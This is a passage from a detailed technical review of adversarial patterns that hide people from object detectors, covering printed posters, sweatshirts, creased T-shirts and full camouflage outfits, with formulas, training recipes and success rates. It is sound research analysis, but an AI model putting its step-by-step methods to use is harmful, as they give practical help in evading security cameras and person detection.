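The team also optimised one patch on pictures of buses and one on pictures of horses, and tested all the patches on the 20 object classes in VOC. The figures are again AP in percent.

| Patch on each object | Person | Bus | Horse | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 61.8 |
| Person patch | 5.5 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
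| Bus patch | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 29.5 |
| Horse patch | 16.0 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 35.3 |

The person patch beat plain grey on all 20 classes and even hid buses better than the bus patch did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because people appear in pictures with almost everything else, so a patch that learns to suppress people also learns about their surroundings. The horse patch did worse on horses than plain grey, so it is hard to say it learned anything about horses.

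These figures should be read with the same caution as the ones above. A grey patch alone lowered the detector's AP on horses by 62 points, from 84.5, and left an AP of 3.0 on aeroplanes, compared with 2.0 for the person patch. For televisions, the pattern caused nearly all of the drop.

### Posters at fifteen locations

For the first physical test, the team printed ten patterns as posters and photographed each one four times in each of 15 places, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They took 630 photographs in total, including 30 without a poster.

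They graded an attack as a success if the detector drew no box for the person with the poster, a partial success if it drew a box that covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. They set the detection cutoff at a raw score of 0 for YOLOv2, and for the other detectors at the value that best balanced missed people against false alarms on COCO. They also computed AP, counting only boxes that overlapped the person with the poster.

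The optimised posters beat the control posters on both measures, and the YOLOv2 pattern had the strongest effect on AP. Patterns that had done well on the computer generally did well in print, but all of them were less effective in print. R50-FPN was the hardest detector to fool and lost only a little accuracy, although its accuracy had fallen to 21.5 in the digital test. FCOS was the easiest, although none of the patches had been optimised on it or on any detector of its kind.

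One control was the YOLOv2 poster held upside down, which has the same colours, shapes and area as the upright poster. Only the arrangement differs, so this is a stricter control than grey or noise. If loud patterns in general confused detectors, the upside-down poster should have worked about as well as the upright one. It performed poorly, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned.

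Three more posters tested choices in the training. The first was trained with no random changes except resizing. As expected, it did worse than the normal YOLOv2 poster by AP, but the gap was smaller when the team counted successes, which suggests that the random changes helped less in these photographs than their reputation implies. The second was trained on INRIA pictures instead of COCO. It hid people from YOLOv2 at an impressive rate but transferred less well, which is a reason to doubt that the KU Leuven patch, also trained on INRIA, would have transferred well. The third was trained with simulated crumpling of the fabric and was weaker than the plain version, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found with their T-shirt.

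### Paper dolls and the camera

Wu and colleagues considered three possible explanations for why the printed patterns lost strength. The camera may degrade the pattern by pixelating and compressing it. Pasting a patch into a photograph leaves artificial edges around it, which may have made the digital attack too easy. Or a large poster may differ from the digital patch in colour and texture.

To separate the possible causes of the losses with little effort, the team made paper dolls. They printed 20 COCO photographs on paper, printed the patches separately at matching sizes, laid the patches on the people and photographed the result. They crumpled some of the patches first, at two levels of severity. A doll keeps the pose, scene and lighting of the original photograph and has a small, crisp patch, so it avoids most of the difficulties of a street. If those difficulties had caused the losses,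 the dolls should have come close to the digital results, but against YOLOv2 they did only slightly better than the posters. Since the paper prints were faithful, the team put most of the loss down to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

The experiment is good evidence against the poster's size and texture as the main cause, but weaker evidence against the artificial edges. Neither a real piece of paper on a photograph nor a real poster has a pasted-in border, so if the digital results were partly due to such borders, dolls and posters would both fall short of them, as they did. The sample is also small, with 20 photographs and one detector.

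In 2024 Wei, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the camera directly in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They photographed the same scene with two cameras and four phones and ran YOLOv5 on the pictures. One participant carried the KU Leuven patch and another carried nothing. The detector's confidence in the person without a patch hardly varied between devices. The patch hid its holder in 35 percent of the pictures from the Canon camera and in none from the iPhone, with 20 pictures per device.

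They then added a small network to the training loop that imitates a camera's image processor, the software that removes noise and adjusts colour and tone before a picture is saved. Their patch had succeeded in 55 to 85 percent of the pictures, depending on the device. Training with the added network, and choosing the processor's settings at each stage to hurt the patch as much as possible, raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent on all six devices. This supports the Maryland diagnosis better than the dolls do, because modelling the suspected cause removed most of the drop in success.

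In the same paper, Wei and colleagues also rebuilt the Maryland patch at a fifth of the person's height and pasted it into INRIA pictures. It hid 12.6 percent of the people from YOLOv5, against 7.3 percent for random noise. When they passed the patch through four simulated image processors, its success rate rose to between 15.8 and 30.4 percent, and the rate for noise rose too. Camera software evidently does not always weaken a patch.

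Printed patterns also degrade with distance, and Cheng, Hu and colleagues describe three causes in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, also from 2024. Air scatters the pattern's light and shifts its colours towards the colour of the sky, the lens and sensor blur it, and the camera's filters alter its contrast and sharpness. Most training loops only shrink the patch, which leaves out all three effects. Blur is the hardest to design around, because each sensor pixel averages over a larger region of the pattern as it moves away, and only the broad areas of colour survive. Cheng and colleagues found that the broad colours that work at 4 metres conflict with those that work at 40, so they optimised the pattern's coarse structure mainly for long range and its fine structure for short range.

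*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measures how distance affects 30 kinds of printed patch, photographed with a recent iPhone. The detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The patches were also less effective in brighter light.

### Eight sweatshirts

Posters are flat and rigid, so their success did not show that a garment would work. Wu and colleagues had eight designs printed on sweatshirts. Four used the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, either as a single panel or with mirrored copies filling the whole shirt. One used the pattern from the crumpling simulation, two came from ensembles, and one was a YOLOv2 pattern tuned further on R50-FPN. They photographed one person in each shirt at ten places, from the front and the back and at two distances. With 40 control photographs in other clothes, the total was 360.

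Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 about 50 percent of the time. Each design appears in only 40 photographs, so chance could move a rate of 50 percent by about 15 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the photographs come in groups of four from the same spot and show the same wearer. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. Mirroring the pattern across the shirt did not make it less effective, although the team had not optimised it for that. The crumpling simulation did make the shirt less effective, as it had the poster.

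The shirts affected AP more than the count of successes. When the detector did find the wearer, it tended to draw several boxes around parts of the body instead of one around the whole person. Suppose it draws one box around the legs, covering the lower 40 percent of the body, and another around the head and shoulders. Both have an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, so AP treats them as two false alarms and one missed person, although somebody watching the screen would see two boxes on a person. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case in a later method, T-SEA. It cut YOLOv5's AP to 21.2 percent on INRIA pictures, the lowest figure among the eight patches they compared, by causing large numbers of extra boxes. When printed and photographed, it hid its holder in at most 5 percent of the pictures from any device.

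The shirts did not transfer well to detectors other than YOLOv2, although the digital patches had. This suggests that when a pattern weakens in the physical world, it loses transferability first. The problem remained in 2025, when *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reported strong transfer to some unseen detectors in digital tests but much weaker transfer in print, where even the best patches were sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose and position.

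FCOS gave the oddest result. It was the detector that posters fooled most easily, and it resisted the shirts well. FCOS has no template boxes. Each point on its output grid estimates how far away the four sides of the surrounding box are, and also gives a "center-ness" score, which is 1 at the middle of the box and falls towards its edges. FCOS multiplies this into its confidence:

$$\text{center-ness} = \sqrt{\frac{\min(l,r)}{\max(l,r)} \times \frac{\min(t,b)}{\max(t,b)}}$$

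Here l, r, t and b are the distances to the left, right, top and bottom sides. A point on the face, halfway across the box and a tenth of the way down, gets √(1 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.33. Even if FCOS assigns a 90 percent probability to a person there, its confidence comes to only 0.3. The detection therefore depends on points near the middle of the body, where people hold a poster. Wu and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the failure, but the pattern must also have contributed, because FCOS still found the person when the white poster and the Seurat poster hid the same points.

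A sweatshirt also covers the middle of the body, so center-ness does not explain why the shirts failed. The team suggests that a shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training pictures than a poster does. A poster is a stiff rectangle that cuts across the outline of the body, while a patterned shirt has sleeves and folds and moves with its wearer, and COCO includes many people in boldly patterned shirts. The team did not test this idea. A direct test would put the same pattern at the same size on a board and on a shirt, with the same person in the same places. Their posters and shirts differed in size and coverage and were tested in different numbers of locations. The folds may also have distorted the parts of the pattern that affected FCOS.

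## A T-shirt pattern for a moving wearer

Wu and colleagues tested their sweatshirts in still photographs. Kaidi Xu and colleagues at Northeastern University, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab designed a T-shirt to hide a person who is walking and tested it on video. Both papers went online in October 2019 and appeared at the same conference the following August. Xu and colleagues found that simulating the way cloth creases during optimisation raised their success rate by about half, while Wu and colleagues found that it made their shirts worse.

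### Why a cardboard patch fails on cloth

The parts of a pattern on cardboard stay in the same positions relative to each other, and the random changes in the KU Leuven loop preserve those positions. But when someone wearing a T-shirt swings an arm while walking, the fabric bunches near the armpit, so one part of the pattern moves while another stays still, and a fold can hide a strip. Wu and colleagues had shown with their upside-down poster that a pattern's effect depends on how its shapes are arranged, and creases disturb that arrangement.

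### Measuring how a shirt creases

The team printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it in an office, a lift, a hallway and two streets. Each of the 40 clips lasted 5 to 10 seconds. They used 30 clips, with 1,469 frames, for training and kept the other ten for the digital test. A standard camera-calibration program located the points where the squares meet, 128 of them (8 × 16) when nothing hid the shirt.

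To compare two frames, the team marked four corners of the shirt by hand in each and computed the change of perspective between them, which corrects for the wearer turning or coming closer. The software then paired each checkerboard point in one frame with the nearest point in the other and dropped any point without a close enough match.

Most of the movement that remains is creasing, which the team described with a thin plate spline. The name refers to the shape a thin metal sheet takes when someone pins it at several points. The spline gives the distance Δ that any point (x, y) on the shirt moves between the two frames:

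$$\Delta(x,y) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Here r_i is the distance from (x, y) to checkerboard point i. The team fitted the formula twice, once for sideways and once for vertical movement. The constant a₀ shifts the whole shirt. The terms with a₁ and a₂ move each point in proportion to its position, which stretches, slants or rotates the shirt. The sum adds the creases, with a bend of strength c_i centred on each checkerboard point.

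Fitting the formula means solving n + 3 linear equations. The first n require the map to move each of the n points by the distance measured in the film. The other three stop the bends from adding up to a shift or stretch that the first three terms already cover. With all 128 points in view, 131 equations determine 131 unknowns.

In an invented example, four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Between two frames, three stay still and the fourth, at (1, 1), moves 0.1 to the right. No shift, stretch, slant or rotation can do this, because each turns a square into a parallelogram and the new shape isn't one. Solving the equations gives a₀ = −0.025, a₁ = a₂ = 0.05 and four bends of strength 0.036, positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative at the other two corners. The resulting map fits all four points exactly and moves the centre of the square by 0.025.

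Repeating the fit over many frames produced a collection of maps taken from real creases. During training, the computer samples maps from this collection and also makes the usual random changes.

### Modelling the printer and the camera

Printing and filming also change a pattern's colours. Thys and colleagues had penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Xu and colleagues instead predicted what each colour would become. They printed a chart of 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X, and fitted a quadratic formula that converts digital colours to photographed ones. During training, the detector receives the converted colours, so if a bright green would come out as a dull olive, the optimiser adjusts the pattern according to how olive affects the detector.

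Hu, Chu and colleagues (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, 2023) later fitted formulas to 729 colours on cloth. A sixth-degree formula best predicted colours left out of the fit, so the quadratic version probably left some error.

The full recipe for a training picture x′ is

$$x' = t_{\text{env}}\Big(A + t\big(B - C + t_{\text{color}}(M \circ t_{\text{TPS}}(\delta + \mu v))\big)\Big)$$

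and it is easiest to read from the inside out. The pattern is δ, and μv is faint random noise that makes the optimisation smoother. The function t_TPS applies one of the measured maps, M confines the result to the shirt's area in the frame, and t_color converts it to the predicted colours. B is the person and C is the part that the pattern replaces. The function t then rescales the person by a factor between 0.5 and 2, varies brightness and contrast, and blurs. Finally, A adds the background and t_env changes the lighting of the whole frame.

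The loss is the highest person score among the boxes that overlap the wearer, plus the total variation penalty of the KU Leuven method. With a weight of 1 on that penalty, the pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 82 percent of digital frames but only 51 percent of filmed ones. At 3 the rates were 74 and 57 percent, and at 5 they were 69 and 55. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first pattern did worst on film because a real camera cannot capture its sharp detail well. They chose a weight of 3. The 57 percent they report is the best of their three filmed results, so it may be slightly too high.

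### Training against two detectors at once

A pattern optimised on YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN alone hid the wearer from the other detector in only 10 to 13 percent of digital frames. To cover both, the team used min-max optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(\delta) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Big\lVert w - \tfrac{1}{N} \Big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

Here φ_i is detector i's average loss, the weights w_i add up to 1, and λg is the smoothness penalty. The inner step raises the weight of whichever detector still finds the wearer most easily, and the outer step changes the pattern to lower the weighted loss. The correction described earlier for driving systems does the opposite, lowering the weight of a detector with a large loss. The middle term pulls the weights towards equality. With γ = 1, the value the team used, losses of 0.8 and 0.4 give weights of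 0.7 and 0.3. With γ = 0 the first detector would get all the weight, and with a very large γ the weights would be nearly equal.

| Pattern optimised on | Hidden from YOLOv2 (% of digital frames) | Hidden from Faster R-CNN (% of digital frames) |
|---|---|---|
| That detector alone | 74 | 61 |
| Both, equal weights | 60 | 32 |
| Both, min-max | 53 | 47 |

Min-max gained 15 points on the harder detector and lost 7 on the easier one. Someone who doesn't know which of the two detectors a camera runs would prefer min-max, because its worse result is 47 percent instead of 32. The team tested joint training only on the computer, and the printed shirts carried patterns trained against a single detector.

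### Filming people in the shirt

The team printed three patterns on white T-shirts of the same style. The first was the KU Leuven rerun mentioned earlier, at a matching size. The second came from their own method without the cloth maps, and the third from the full method. They filmed two or three people walking, one of them in a patterned shirt, in 24 clips with 928 frames. Some clips showed places and people not in the training videos.

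A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes in the same frame. The success rates depend on the detection threshold of 0.7, at which both detectors found people in ordinary clothing more than 97 percent of the time. The shirt covers no more of the body than an ordinary one, so covering the body cannot explain these results, though it partly explained the results for posters.

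| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, no cloth maps | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth maps | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

In filmed tests against YOLOv2, the full method beat the KU Leuven one by 39 points. The cloth maps account for 20 of those points, and the other differences between the two methods, including the colour formula, account for 19. Against Faster R-CNN, the maps added 21 points and the other changes added 12.

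The full method worked best indoors, with success rates of 64 percent against YOLOv2 and 50 percent against Faster R-CNN. Outdoors the rates fell to 47 and 42 percent, which the team attributes to changing light. In new places with new people they were 59 and 48 percent, so the pattern was not simply fitted to its training videos.

A filmed clip had 39 frames on average. At a 57 percent success rate, YOLOv2 would still find the wearer in about 17 of them, more than enough to trigger a system that raises an alarm on a single detection. Averaging the loss over frames allows this, because a pattern that does very well in most frames can do badly in a few and still have a low average loss. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. With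 its settings, a frame with a loss of 0.9 would get about three times the weight of one with a loss of 0.3.

Xu and colleagues also filmed five new people with two phones, to see how pose and surroundings affect the shirt against YOLOv2.

| Condition | Without cloth maps | With cloth maps |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |
| Running in place | 52% | 63% |
| Office | 69% | 73% |
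| Car park | 53% | 65% |
| Crossroads | 51% | 54% |

The maps helped in all six conditions, but by 10 points on average, half as much as in the main test. They helped most with crouching. Sitting hides part of the shirt from the camera, and a map of the creases can't make up for that. Busy surroundings mattered less than pose. The shirt worked well up to 20 degrees from face-on and up to 4 metres away. At 30 degrees the rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly.

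### Does simulating the cloth help?

Wu and colleagues also used thin plate splines, but with random maps instead of measured ones. The resulting pattern did worse than their plain YOLOv2 pattern, whether pasted into photographs or printed on posters or sweatshirts. They concluded that such complicated distortions make the pattern harder to train.

Two of those three results are unsurprising, because posters and pasted patches don't crease, and a pattern that gives up some strength to survive creasing should do worse on them than one that doesn't. Only the sweatshirt result contradicts Xu and colleagues, who found a benefit on film against both detectors and in every place and pose they tried. The sweatshirt result rests on photographs of one person, 40 per design.

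The measured maps may explain part of the difference. Random maps can bend a pattern in ways that cloth never does, so the optimiser adapts the pattern to distortions that no camera will record. Random maps can also work if they follow the structure of the garment. In a 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues tested this on 3D models of a T-shirt and trousers. A flat layout of a garment puts the front and back panels far apart although a seam joins them, so a simple warp can drag the background onto the chest. The team therefore warped the pattern on a second layout that keeps joined edges together, and also bent the 3D body at random. They printed one pattern trained with these distortions and one trained without, and filmed three actors turning in a circle. Against Faster R-CNN, the pattern trained with the distortions succeeded in 85.94 percent of frames, compared with 19.27 percent for the other.

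That gap probably overstates what warping would add to a pattern trained on photographs. The pattern made without the distortions was trained on a single rigid 3D figure, whereas photographs already show many bodies and poses. But the test shows that designers can benefit from modelling the cloth without filming a checkerboard shirt, and some now simulate the motion too. *AdvSerial* (2026) animates a clothed 3D body, so the optimisation accounts for bending limbs and distorted fabric.

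Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) give some evidence in *DAP* that training is difficult. They used an image generator to make natural-looking patches. Adding noise, rotation and creases to the training weakened the patch, and the AP of a small YOLOv3 detector rose from 23.43 to 29.82 percent. They attribute this to the limited range of images that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues did not have that limit because they changed the pixels directly.

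Xu and colleagues also gave their optimiser an easier task. It made 5,000 passes over 1,469 similar frames, whereas Wu and colleagues' optimiser made 400 passes over 10,000 varied photographs. The narrow training set may make the pattern less effective on other images. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) copied the published T-shirt pattern and KU Leuven patch onto INRIA photographs. The T-shirt pattern lowered YOLOv2's AP to 74.4 percent, and the KU Leuven patch lowered it to 35.2 percent. They attribute the T-shirt pattern's weaker effect to its different training data. The comparison favours the KU Leuven patch, which its designers had optimised on INRIA.

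The wearer's movement may matter as much as the training. Wu and colleagues photographed thick sweatshirts, which probably crease less than a T-shirt on a walking person, so their pattern had the drawbacks of the harder training and little chance to benefit from it. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), another attack on YOLOv2, models wrinkles and the curve of the body, yet its printed clothes succeeded in up to 100 percent of static tests and only 77 percent of moving ones. An experiment to separate these explanations would train three patterns on the same images, one with no maps, one with random maps and one with measured maps, and film the same people walking in each. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran it.

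## Full outfits that work from every side

The T-shirt that Xu and colleagues filmed lost much of its effect once the wearer turned 30 degrees from the camera, but street cameras record people from every direction. From 2022, several teams therefore covered whole outfits with a pattern, so that part of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

### Why a chest patch fails when the wearer turns

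As a wearer turns, part of the chest pattern disappears behind an arm or the curve of the body, and the rest appears squeezed sideways. Hu and colleagues named this the segment-missing problem in their 2022 paper on AdvTexture, the first of these outfits. The optimiser adjusts a whole patch at once, so the colours in one corner may work only together with those in the others.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, used INRIA photographs to measure how much masking part of a patch weakens it. The whole KU Leuven patch lowered YOLOv2's AP to 32.9 percent, but AP rose to 51.5 percent with a tenth of the patch masked and to 74.7 percent with 30 percent masked. They then trained a new patch, dividing it into blocks at each step and making 20 to 50 percent of them transparent at random, so that the remaining blocks had to lower the score on their own. The new patch left AP at 20.1 percent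 when whole, 22.4 percent with a tenth masked and 45.9 percent with 30 percent masked.

Repeating a patch all over the garment doesn't work well, because the camera sees pieces of several copies and perhaps no complete one. When Hu and colleagues tiled the KU Leuven patch and pasted random crops of the tiling onto people, YOLOv2's AP was 82.7 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the intact patch.

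### A texture that works in every crop

AdvTexture is a repeating pattern. Any crop of a certain size should lower the detector's score, so a tailor can cut the cloth anywhere. The optimisation has two stages.

The first stage trains a generator, a small neural network that turns random numbers z into a patch. Each patch τ has an energy U, which is the average score of the detector's boxes when people wear the patch, plus a smoothness penalty. The generator should produce patches with the probability

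$$p_{\text{adv}}(\tau) = \frac{e^{-U(\tau)}}{Z_U}$$

where Z_U is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A patch with an energy of 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with an energy of 3. Nobody can compute Z_U, because it covers every possible patch, so the team minimised an equivalent objective that doesn't contain it:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\tau)\big] - I(\tau, z)$$

The first term favours patches that hide people. I is the mutual information between the patch and the random numbers, which is high when different numbers give different patches. Without it, the generator could return the same patch for every input.

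The generator uses only convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small window of inputs with the same weights everywhere. The statistics of a crop therefore don't depend on its position on the cloth. Hu and colleagues trained the generator on a 9 × 9 grid of random inputs, which produces 324 × 324 pixels, and a larger grid produces a larger cloth.

The second stage freezes the generator and optimises its input, a block of 4 × 4 cells. It treats the block as a torus, so a window that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge. Each step cuts a 9 × 9 window at a random position and lowers the energy of the resulting patch. Because the windows cross the joins as often as any other place, the finished block repeats without weak seams. The team calls this toroidal cropping.

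The table compares versions of the method by YOLOv2's AP on INRIA photographs, with patches cropped at random.

| Pattern | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 96.3 |
| Large pattern, 36 times the area of a crop, optimised directly | 85.5 |
| Toroidal cropping without the generator | 66.4 |
| Generator without the second stage | 47.0 |
| Both stages | 36.2 |

The generator contributes most. Optimising a large pattern directly works badly, probably because each step changes only the small part inside the crop.

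### AdvTexture on film

A tailor sewed T-shirts, skirts and dresses from printed polyester. Two men and a woman wore them and turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The team counted a frame as a success if no box above the confidence threshold had an IoU above 0.5 with the person, and averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

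Against YOLOv2, the T-shirt's success rate was close to 100 percent from the front and back, but lower from the sides, where the camera sees little cloth. The tiled KU Leuven and T-shirt patterns stayed below 50 percent at almost every angle. Coverage made a large difference, with a dress scoring 89 percent, a T-shirt 77 and a skirt 29. Random colours scored 9 percent. The T-shirt's rate fell from 79 percent at 1.6 metres to 26 percent at 7 metres.

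Hu and colleagues optimised separate shirts for four detectors, including Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also traces each object's outline. They then tested every shirt on the other detectors. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Shirt optimised on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 |
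| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 |

The shirts made for YOLO failed completely or almost completely against Faster R-CNN, while the Faster R-CNN shirt had some effect on every detector tested. Wu and colleagues had found the reverse with patches pasted into photographs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they produce many more boxes, which gives them more chances to find the person.

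The rates in the YOLOv3 column hold only when the wearer appears at a suitable size. YOLOv3 detects people at three scales, and the pattern mainly suppressed the middle one. The filmed people were outside that scale's size range, so the team halved the size of the frames before running YOLOv3.

The counting rule exaggerates the Faster R-CNN shirt's success even more. In 2023 Hu and colleagues rendered people wearing AdvTexture and counted successful attacks on Faster R-CNN under stricter and looser overlap limits. A box counts as a detection if it overlaps the person by more than the limit.

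| Pattern (success rate in %) | IoU limit 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AdvTexture | 99.98 | 87.1 | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| AdvCaT, their new pattern | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

With a limit of 0.01, AdvTexture almost never succeeded, so in nearly every image Faster R-CNN drew a confident box that at least touched the wearer, though it was the wrong size or in the wrong place. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in *VFACamou*, where AdvTexture's success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 62 percent at a limit of 0.5 to 8 percent at 0.01. Much of the 93 percent on film may therefore be frames in which an operator would still have seen a box on or near the wearer.

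Cheng and colleagues combined toroidal cropping with their random erasing and compared the result with AdvTexture on YOLOv2, using three wearers and three kinds of garment. When filmed from all sides, their clothes succeeded in 96 percent of frames, compared with 81 percent for AdvTexture. At 4.5 metres, the rates were 86 percent for their clothes and 33 percent for AdvTexture. They also used an IoU threshold of 0.5, and say their clothes sometimes cause the detector to put boxes in the wrong position.

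### Camouflage built from a few colours

AdvTexture is visually conspicuous. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which tests adversarial clothing on defended detectors, classes AdvTexture's optimisation as a patch method. AdvCaT, the 2023 pattern, imitates digital camouflage, which consists of blocky regions in a few colours. It starts from a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. The flat layout of the 3D garment matches the pieces a tailor cuts, so the team could print the optimised pattern and sew the pieces together.

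Camouflage is hard to optimise because each pixel must be green, brown or black. A tiny change in the design usually changes no pixels, so the gradient is zero. Hu and colleagues made the choice of colour smooth in two steps.

The first step decides where the regions lie. Each colour i has a set of control points b_ij scattered over the cloth, and a pixel at position x gets a weight for each colour:

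$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert}{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

The probability p_i that the pixel takes colour i is high when one of that colour's points is near. If there is one green point at distance 2 and one brown point at distance 3, the pixel is green with 73 percent probability when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 0.2. As α approaches zero, every pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which divides the cloth into polygons called a Voronoi diagram. Moving a control point changes the probabilities gradually, so the gradient gives the direction to move it. A separate penalty keeps points of the same colour apart, because crowded points would make tiny polygons.

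The second step turns probabilities into a colour. For each colour, the computer adds a random number g_i to log p_i and picks the colour with the highest total. If the numbers come from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, this picks colour i with probability exactly p_i. Picking a maximum has no useful gradient either, so training replaces it with a weighted mix of the colours c_i, known as the Gumbel-softmax:

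$$c(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature τ controls how close the mix comes to a single colour. In an invented example, green, brown and black have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and random draws of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3.

| Temperature | Green | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 38% | 0% |
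| 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The team trained at 0.3 and used the hard choice for testing and printing.

During training, the computer rendered the clothed figure from all sides against 376 background pictures. It more often chose angles at which the detector was most confident. It then lowered the detector's score for the person box that best overlapped the figure. The team also warped the cloth and the body at random, as described in the previous section.

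AdvCaT succeeded in 99 percent of rendered images against Faster R-CNN, 95 percent against YOLOv3 and 89 percent against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Random camouflage reached 6 percent at most. On film, the Faster R-CNN pattern succeeded in 86 percent of 192 frames, which showed actors of nearly the same height 3 metres from the camera. The rate was almost the same indoors and outdoors, and stayed above 61 percent at distances under 4 metres. Faster R-CNN never missed the actors in random camouflage. AdvCaT's 86 percent is stronger evidence than AdvTexture's 93 percent, because AdvCaT was tested with an IoU limit of 0.1.

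Transfer between detectors was again uneven. In rendered images, the Faster R-CNN pattern succeeded 92 percent of the time against Mask R-CNN and 65 percent against Deformable DETR, but only 28 percent against YOLOv3 and 18 percent against YOLOv2.

Other teams measured much lower success rates for AdvCaT. Yan and colleagues got 3.6 percent against Faster R-CNN, while Hu and colleagues had reported 99 percent against the same detector in rendered images. Yan's team tested it on human figures that walked and bent in many poses, whereas Hu's team trained it on 3D models that were only moderately deformed. Teams also have little reason to tune a rival's method when they rerun it, so movement probably accounts for only part of the gap.

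### Optimising over a whole walk

In November 2025 Zhou and colleagues added a hat to the shirt and trousers and optimised all three over complete walking sequences, using the frame-weighted loss from the previous section.

One method starts from shop photographs of patterned garments and reduces each to six colours. It converts those colours to printing inks and back, which replaces any that a printer cannot reproduce. Up to 600 control points per colour then define the pattern, as in AdvCaT. A pretrained neural network simulates how the cloth moves on a walking body, with the fabric varied at random from light and soft to heavy and stiff. The renderer shows the walk from above, at elevations of 40 to 70 degrees, because security cameras usually hang overhead.

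The team optimised on YOLOv3 and used two main measures. The first is the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, averaged over the videos, with a detection threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.1. The second is the share of videos in which the detector misses the wearer in every frame.

| Version (printed and filmed) | Frames missed (%) | Videos missed throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|
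| Full method | 86.2 | 39.6 |
| No hat | 61.7 | 12.5 |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6 | 2.1 |

The second column matters more for a system that raises an alarm on a single detection. Even with the full outfit, the detector found the wearer at least once in about 60 percent of clips, and each clip lasted only 3 seconds. The team attributes the hat's large effect to the head being a strong cue that a person is present. The last row also bears on the dispute between Wu and Xu over simulated creases, because simulating the physics of the moving garment raised the filmed rate by 30 points here.

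The filmed test used 48 clips per version, half indoors and half outdoors, shot from 12 directions around the wearer. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many people wore the outfit. They give the camera's elevation as about 65 degrees, but a camera 2.5 to 3 metres up and 3 metres away looks down at the middle of the body at only about 30 degrees. They may have measured the angle from the vertical.

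The printed outfit transferred better than any earlier one. It hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84 percent of frames, from YOLOX in 81 percent, from SSD in 70 percent and from Deformable DETR in 63 percent. These rates have no control in ordinary clothes. Detectors miss more people from unusual angles, and in the rendered tests the weakest rival pattern scored 29 percent against YOLOv3, so the viewing angle may explain some of the success.

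### Learnable tiles

Wang, Long and colleagues (August 2026), in *AdvTiles*, argue that control points give too little control over fine detail, because a few points fix the shape of a whole region. Their method builds the cloth from a set of 76 small square tiles. The optimiser chooses which tile goes into each cell of a grid. It can also change each tile by shifting or resizing its colour regions, sharpening their borders or making their outlines more jagged.

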